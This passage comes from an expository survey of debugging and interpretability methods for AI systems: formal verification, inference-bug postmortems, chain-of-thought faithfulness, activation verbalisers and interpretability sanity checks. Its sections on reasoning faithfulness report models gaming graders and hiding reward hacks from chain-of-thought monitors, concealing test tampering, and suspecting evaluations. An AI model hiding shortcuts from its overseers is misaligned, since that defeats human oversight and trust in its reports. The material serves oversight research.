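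The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and the start-up code are correct. But if a verified kernel misbehaves, the investigator can skip most of the C code and look for a false assumption or a mistake in the specification.

### Proofs written by AI

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann expected AI to change these costs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can write any amount of nonsense in a proof without doing harm, because a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs.

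Ten months later, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic and its partner Theorem had produced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz harnesses, small test programs that feed a library random bytes to try to crash it. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem. It compiles the harness and library into one program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that make memory errors cause a crash. Software then generates the specification, essentially that the program never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude writes the proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proof checker Rocq accepts or rejects it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves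 the patched version.

The pipeline found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. The proofs concern compiled code, so unlike the seL4 proof, they do not depend on the compiler being correct, but they do rely on models of the processor and of single-threaded Linux programs. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a whole Linux program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V ones.

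Lim and colleagues object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. Their example is an invented library that reads data in chunks, with a harness that reads once and stops. The read function compares the requested length with the size of the whole stream instead of the bytes remaining, so reading 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream runs 16 bytes past the end. The pipeline could correctly prove the harness safe for every input, but any program that read twice could hit the bug.

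In the 29 real libraries that Lim and colleagues examined, the harnesses used an average of 22.1 percent of the available functions. The researchers built replacements that can call the functions in any legal order and reach 89.3 percent, but published these as challenges, without proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, but the low usage in existing harnesses supports their view.

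### Three bugs in the software around Claude

The debugging routine has also explained bad answers from a language model. In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the models, rather than to the models' parameters.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour. The second bug was a faulty configuration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked questions in English got Thai characters in the reply. Engineers undid the configuration change and added a test for unexpected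 characters.

The third bug was harder to find. Before picking a token, the software narrows the choice to the most probable ones, and it did this with a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until late August, when engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause of the original problem. The bug then came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The engineers eventually reproduced it in a short piece of code that failed on Google's TPU chips but worked on ordinary processors, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

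They could explain these failures because each part had a clear function. For example, anyone can check whether a method for finding the most probable tokens finds them. Nobody has a comparable description of what a given neuron or attention layer in Claude should do.

Even so, the investigation took weeks. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. They never reproduced the third bug on Sonnet 4 and undid the change there as a precaution. Ordinary software does not always meet its own standard, and automation only partly helps. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, deliberately caused faults in a system serving language models and tried 24 automated methods for locating them. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best. Those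 that follow a request from one service to the next largely failed, because much of the work in such systems happens inside a single service.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

With a language model, even the first step of the routine, reproducing the failure, may not work, because the software picks tokens partly at random. If it has a 99 percent chance of picking the same token each time, a second run will reproduce a 500-token answer less than 1 percent of the time.

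Engineers can tell the software always to take the most probable token, but two runs may still differ because of rounding. Claude's next-token probabilities were in bf16, a 16-bit format with about eight binary digits of precision. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, so the order of addition matters:

$$(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 \qquad\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) = 258$$

A server handles many users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which its chips add numbers. This changes the results only slightly, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from that token. Anthropic's workaround addressed a related problem. Some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, so their results differed on which token was most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared from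 consideration.

Other programs that use random numbers or add in parallel have the same difficulty, and engineers know how to deal with it. They can record the random seed, the batch and the exact software version, or write code in which the batch size does not affect the order of addition, though such code is usually somewhat slower.

### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should provide quantitative guarantees like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. They think testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without human intervention, they would infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. This inference is generous, since a car that fails on average once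 per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of passing the test. It also no longer holds if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

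A medical assistant that proposes drug doses could work this way. In a deliberately crude world model with invented numbers, a dose of $D$ milligrams spreads through a volume of $V$ litres in the patient's body, where $V$ is somewhere between 20 and 40. The specification is that the concentration never exceeds 10 milligrams per litre. The verifier therefore has to establish that

$$\frac{D}{V} \le 10 \quad \text{for every } V \text{ from 20 to 40}$$

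The worst case is $V = 20$, so it approves doses up to 200 milligrams and blocks the rest.

This check requires no knowledge of the network that proposed the dose. Dalrymple and colleagues emphasise that a guarantee can hold even for a system that nobody can interpret, so no one has to prove anything about the network itself. If an approved dose of 150 milligrams poisons someone, the fault must lie in the world model, the specification, the patient's data or the checking software. Perhaps the patient was a child with a volume of 5 litres, which would make the concentration 30 milligrams per litre. An investigator could establish that without finding out why the network suggested 150.

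### How much can anyone specify?

Few dangers are as simple as a drug spreading through a tank of water, and Dalrymple and colleagues address the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee over $n$ steps should hold with probability at least

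$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If each step has an independent one in 10,000 chance of error, the probability of having made no errors is 90 percent after 1,000 steps but only 14 percent after 20,000. An agent that runs for weeks would therefore need an extremely accurate world model.

They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world. This is less convincing, because a network may predict well in a way that nobody can audit, and an agent can do harm, such as deleting a customer's database, without predicting much. Their remaining reply is better: every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can dispute them before an accident and check them after one.

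Human behaviour is especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest requiring the specification to hold across a whole range of possible behaviour. This is safe but may be too cautious to be useful. If the dose checker had to assume that patients might take any number of pills at once, it could approve hardly any prescriptions.

Writing the specification may be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a network, which brings back the problems of interpretability. Another of their options is a logical specification that uses a neural network to recognise concepts such as harm. But if that network made a mistake, the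 investigator would have a second failure to explain.

The objection that proofs take too much work has held up worst. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to make proofs much easier, and the work on 123 libraries supports this. But the only environment those proofs had to model was a processor and an operating system.

Some harmful actions are about as easy to specify. A small program could inspect an agent's commands and refuse any that delete a production database, and engineers could verify that program much as they verified seL4. The program would stop the deletion at step 180 whatever had gone wrong in the network. It would not stop an agent from overwriting every record with blanks unless the specification also ruled that out.

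## Do a model's words, or words read from its activations, give its reasons?

A program that blocks an agent from deleting a database does not explain why the agent tried. Investigators usually start with the agent's written reasoning, which is the easiest place to look. They can also ask the model afterwards, or use newer tools that turn its activations into words. All of these explanations can be as unfaithful as a saliency map, and they are tempting to believe because they are in readable English.

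### Hints that models use without mentioning

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning gives its real reasons by adding something to the prompt that could change the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In the best-known test of this kind, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is C. If a model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint probably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

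Models also change their answers by chance, so the counting takes some care. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions when a hint is added, and mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases. The rate of mentioning the hint is then 25 percent. But if rerunning the questions without a hint produces 20 switches to the same answers, the hint caused only about 180 of the switches, and the rate is closer to 28 percent.

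*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the experiment on a broad range of open-weight reasoning models. The rates at which they acknowledged hints differed by as much as 50 percentage points, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another's. The rates also varied with the type of hint. Models acknowledged hints that let them game a grader 77.7 percent of the time, though the researchers had expected this to be rare. They acknowledged unethical hints, such as stolen answers, 79.4 percent of the time. These rates may be high because training encourages models to point out ethical violations. If so, written reasoning may be better at revealing a flagrant cause than an ordinary one, such as a user's offhand opinion.

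These experiments probably understate how much written reasoning reveals on hard tasks. Each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a model can complete only a limited number of steps before it has to write an intermediate result. It can follow a hint within that limit, but not carry out a long calculation. An agent that spends three hours repairing a program therefore has to write down much of its work. The text may still omit its motive, as resampling suggested in the case where DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering with a test.

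### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can make written reasoning less informative. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. If shortcuts also raise its score on the task, training favours taking them without mentioning them.

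Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words related to hacking (taking shortcuts to a higher score) became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

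If those signs track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of the run for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of the scoring, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

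Anthropic, like Google, has made this mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that misleading reasoning may cause people investigating a failure to wrongly conclude that harmful behaviour was unintentional. Later models can also inherit the problem if developers train them on the reasoning of earlier ones.

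Penalising only a model's final output may still make its written reasoning less faithful. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised a model only for mentioning in its final output that it had cheated, and the mention disappeared from its reasoning too. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report that OpenAI uses an architectural technique called recurrent depth, which could also make written reasoning less faithful, though nobody has observed this problem with the company's Astra model.

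### Asking the model afterwards

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to treat a model's later explanation of its action as weak evidence. When questioned, the model can reread the whole transcript and draw conclusions that played no part in the original action. Its answer is also useful only if the model is honest, which may be what the investigator is trying to establish.

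Researchers have also tested whether models can report their internal states at all, by changing those states. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in a model's activations for each word in its vocabulary. In an experiment described in *J-Space* (2026), an article explaining their work, they told Claude that they might inject a thought, added the direction for "lightning" to its activations, and asked whether it had noticed anything, and Claude reported lightning. Across 100 concepts, Claude named the right one in a majority of trials.

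This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had computed the directions by finding what makes the model more likely to say each word. Another experiment avoids part of this problem by starting with a concept the model had chosen. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "soccer" was active before the answer, and when they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Its report evidently depended on something already in the activations.

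But a model's reports and its behaviour can depend on different parts of the same activations. Given a Spanish passage, Claude could continue it in Spanish or name a famous author who wrote in that language. After researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez but still continued the passage in good Spanish. If a failure comes from the kind of processing that kept the text in Spanish, the model's account of the failure may be wrong even without any deception. Naming a sport is also much easier than identifying which of many influences led to an action.

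### The Jacobian lens

The directions in these experiments come from the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. It improves on an older tool, the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. That works fairly well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concept in a different direction, in which case the logit lens produces gibberish.

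The Jacobian lens corrects for this by estimating what the remaining layers usually do. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and let $h_{\text{final},t'}$ be the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each number in the final stream changes when each number in the earlier one changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

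$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the model's general tendency to put a concept into words. To read an activation, they multiply it by this table and apply the model's usual final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

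Here norm is the model's own rescaling of the stream, $W_U$ turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, giving a ranked list of words.

Suppose a stream has only two numbers, and the final step uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second for "legs". Suppose also that the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. If the activation is (0.2, 0.9), the logit lens ranks "legs" first. The Jacobian lens applies the swap, gets (0.9, 0.2) and ranks "spider" first.

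Gurnee and colleagues then intervened to check whether the network uses these words. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two values. They changed nothing else, including the direction for "6". The answer changed to 6, which is good evidence that the model used "spider" to work out its answer.

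The swaps often fail. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. *J-Space* reports that such swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and that doubling the swaps' strength raised this to 101.

The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. In the middle layers, only about 25 of its directions are strongly active at once, and they account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions would. Suppressing them leaves the model almost unable to solve problems that need a hidden intermediate step, but it keeps much of its fluency. An investigator could therefore use the lens to look for a mistaken conclusion, but it may show nothing about a failure in more automatic processing.

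### Outside assessments of the lens

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review of the paper. The reviewer repeated some of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found strong evidence that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, which the lens reads imperfectly. The reviewer judged the lens clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses in model forensics, but less useful for confirming them. In one transcript, the lens suggested an explanation the reviewer had not thought of: the model had taken some search results for an attempt to hijack its instructions. The lens shows which concepts are present but not how the network arrived at them, and there was little data on false positives.

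The reviewer was also cautious about some of the interventions. Researchers suppress words such as "fake" to find out whether a model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test. This also makes the model less likely to write those words, and the change in its text may cause the change in behaviour.

One reader of the review tested the lens on a small model that followed hints without saying so. The lens detected this somewhat better than a simple word-counting method, but by less than the margin the reader had set in advance.

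Another experimenter compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model would produce next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one.

A programming error is unlikely, since the code passed sensible checks. The test probably explains much of the result, because it scores a lens on predicting the next token, whereas the Jacobian lens is supposed to find concepts like "spider" that may never appear in the output. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and such small models may have few hidden intermediate steps to find. The experimenter fitted the Jacobian lens on only 30 text sequences, but 150 made little difference, and in Anthropic's own tests ten prompts worked nearly as well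 as a thousand. The Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because looking ahead is part of its purpose. Anyone who wants to use the Jacobian lens on a new model should first check that it works there.

### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words can be hard to interpret. "Reward" might mean that a model is trying to please a grader or that it is reading about dog training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, also at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders to produce whole sentences instead. Anthropic has since used them on transcripts from its own incidents, and the resulting sentences suggested motives that the models had not written down.

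A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. With $h$ for the activation, $z$ for the description, $V$ for the verbaliser and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimises

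$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective does not require the description to be readable. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a text. They also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from this starting point. After this initial training, the descriptions account for about 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations, and further training raises this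 to between 60 and 80 percent. The summaries are one reason the descriptions sound like thoughts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

Suppose there were only two activations, one from a text about cats and one from a text about dogs. If the verbaliser described the cat activation as "dogs" and the dog activation as "cats", and the reconstructor had learned the same reversal, reconstruction would be perfect but both descriptions would be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is general, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does. They compare this to the problem with written reasoning, and to studies in which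 people's accounts of their own minds do not match the processes behind their behaviour.

A complete reversal is unlikely in practice, because training starts from sensible summaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models do not rely heavily on a code hidden in the wording. But this test would not catch a consistent falsehood, because a description that wrongly mentions dogs would still mention them after translation.

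False details can remain in a description because they help the reconstructor. For a text about Korean history, one description wrongly named a historical source that the text did not mention, but the name still pointed the reconstructor towards Korean history. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so the size of the harm is a poor guide to whether any one claim is true.

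The objective can also fail to reward true and useful information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, give an example in which an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability. With no description, the best guess has an average squared error of 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but guessing "right" then gives an error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The average is still 2, so the verbaliser gains nothing by providing the description.

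### How often the descriptions are wrong

Lek and colleagues measured false claims in the descriptions produced by the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each description into separate claims and checked them against the text the target model had read. A different judge saw only the description and had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates.

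| Model under study | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of description they take up | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

The descriptions are informative but mostly unsupported. One text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name of someone called Jonn Hart. A description of it correctly indicated that the text was about a person's real name, but gave three invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis".

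An unsupported claim can still be true of the activation. If a model guesses that a user is Russian and the text never says so, a correct description of that guess would count as unsupported. The rates therefore measure agreement with the text, not with the network's computation. They are still worrying, because people can check claims about the text, and there is no obvious reason why claims about the model's motives, which they can't check, should be more accurate.

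More training does not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their own autoencoders stayed roughly flat as training continued. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success by adding a short final stage in which a judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged.

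*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time, which seems sensible because a single description often mixes true and false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. They then test the important claims by other means. In one case, a deliberately faulty tool gave Claude Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this.

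Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by editing it. In another experiment, they told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

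There is no direct way to check a description that says a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions became more or less common when they should. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts had at least one such description, and on 7 of those evaluations the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions usually became less common when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They appeared twice in 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both times in conversations about designing evaluations. These results support using the descriptions to compare sets of transcripts, but not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

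The verbaliser also generates around 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position is impractical in transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. An investigator then has to choose which positions to describe, and could easily miss the step that explains the agent's failure.

### The hint experiment again

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether these descriptions could identify a cause they already knew. They gave 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, a small model. In the first 30, a black square marked the correct option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the misleading square to find out whether the square had caused the error. A judge model then had to identify the cause from a description of the activation at the square.

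The judge's accuracy stopped improving after the first fifth of the autoencoder's training, and none of the changes that helped on other tasks made a clear difference. The same autoencoders were better at revealing what Qwen had recognised. For example, Qwen identified the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay. When a broken tool led Qwen to make up a record, some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", although this test's results varied a lot between training runs.

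Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an earlier study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An activation could show that Qwen had noticed the square without showing that its answer depended on it. The researchers learned whether it did by removing the square and running the question again.

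## Are the reported features and circuits really there?

A natural language autoencoder describes any activation fluently, even when most of the description is unsupported. Critics argue more broadly that probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches find patterns whether or not the patterns mean anything. If so, an investigator learns very little from finding a suspicious feature behind a failure.

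### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 places and a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm at each, about ten will seem to respond even if none of them do.

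*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) repeats the demonstration on a copy of the language model BERT with random parameters, which has learned nothing. A probe on its activations still distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The probe was working properly, because even a random network's activations depend on the words of the review, and words like "awful" indicate its sentiment. But someone who saw only the probe's accuracy might conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

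Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates. An estimate needs error bars, which show how much the explanation changes with the data, the random seed and the settings. It also needs a null hypothesis, such as that a random network of the same design would do just as well. If a method scores $T$ on the trained network and $T_b$ on the $b$-th of $B$ random copies, the test is

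$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, all scoring below the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

They applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random copies each. Sentiment probes beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but none was clearly better than probes on the random copies. Part-of-speech probes were clearly better only at the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The model's initial encoding of the words accounted for about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers reduced this to 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the end of the network, the difference between trained and random layers was far too large to be chance.

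A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, since the input words already carry much of it. The test measures what the trained layers add for that probe, which is usually what researchers want to make claims about.

### Readable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this control for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

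A language model first described each feature from passages that activated it. The model was then given passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marked tokens had activated the feature. The feature's score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

The random versions did worse than the trained ones in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as models grew, and the results overlapped in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's encoding with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

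A short calculation suggests why random networks give readable features. Suppose the encoding of a text is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the concepts present and is mostly zeros. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The concepts are the same and only their directions have changed, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Real layers are also nonlinear, but in toy experiments random networks preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it.

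The features did differ in a way the score did not capture. In random networks, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In later layers of the trained networks, more of them responded to a range of words with a common meaning, such as economic development. Heap and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and they cite a chess study in which the trained network gave much better features than a random one. Their result mainly undermines the use of a high readability score as proof that a feature is part of what the network learned.

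### What a good reconstruction leaves out

Another control keeps the trained network and randomises part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each feature a random direction and let training move it only slightly. On Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, these features scored 0.88 for readability, against 0.90 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They also did as well as the ordinary features on a test of editing facts, in which changing some features should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people there speak.

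"Slightly" is generous, though. The rule was a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the random start $r$, which allows a direction such as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ and $u$ have length 1 and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. A feature can therefore turn a long way towards something real. The part of the autoencoder that decides when each feature is active could also learn freely. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to around 0.6. Learned directions do matter, but the usual scores are poor at showing how much.

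Korznikov and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They created 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time, with some directions up to 20,000 times as common as others. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

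Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones. Missing a rare direction adds so little to the average error that training does little to recover it. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the directions behind an unusual failure have been found.

### Features that change with the random seed

If a sparse autoencoder recovers the network's own features, training it again should produce the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values, then paired each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other. They counted a feature as shared if the pair's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 percent of features were shared between dictionaries of about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M,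 and 30 percent between dictionaries of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

The overlap in features was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. The older design, which penalizes feature strengths, was more consistent. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared.

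Some of the unmatched features track real patterns. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Each dictionary therefore seems to miss some real patterns that another would find. A larger dictionary may also replace one general feature with several specific ones. A feature for words beginning with L can fail to activate on "lion" because a separate feature for lions activates instead, and someone who checked only the general feature would draw the wrong conclusion.

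Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a network uses. Investigators can still use a dictionary to find directions, because they can test a direction by intervening on it, whichever dictionary suggested it. It is much riskier to argue that a model lacks some dangerous feature because one dictionary does not contain it.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

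More data would narrow the error bars on an estimate, but it cannot help when two explanations fit all the evidence equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. The refund promise is an example, because either of two passages in the prompt could trigger it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same problem inside a network.

Suppose an agent issues a delete command ($Y = 1$) whenever the user's message contains "clean up" ($X = 1$). Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, each copy $X$, and $Y = A \text{ OR } B$. A common way to test a circuit is to set everything outside it to zero. The output still equals $X$ whether only $A$ or only $B$ is left. Both circuits contain one neuron, so we can't choose between them even by preferring the simplest explanation.

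Switching off single neurons in the whole network does separate the explanations. With "clean up" in the message, the outputs are as follows:

| Intervention | Real network | Predicted by $A$ alone | Predicted by $B$ alone | Predicted by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off $A$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch off $B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons is right every time. An engineer who relied on the first circuit and removed $A$ would not have stopped the deletions. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which parts can take over for one another, and the backup may work only on some inputs.

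In an earlier study, Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation for very small networks and usually found that many fitted. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem seems to persist in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but is fairly harmless there because the different circuits did the same job and could replace one another. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different but defensible choices of analysis could produce circuits that were not interchangeable. An investigator's conclusion could then depend on a setting that the final report barely mentions.

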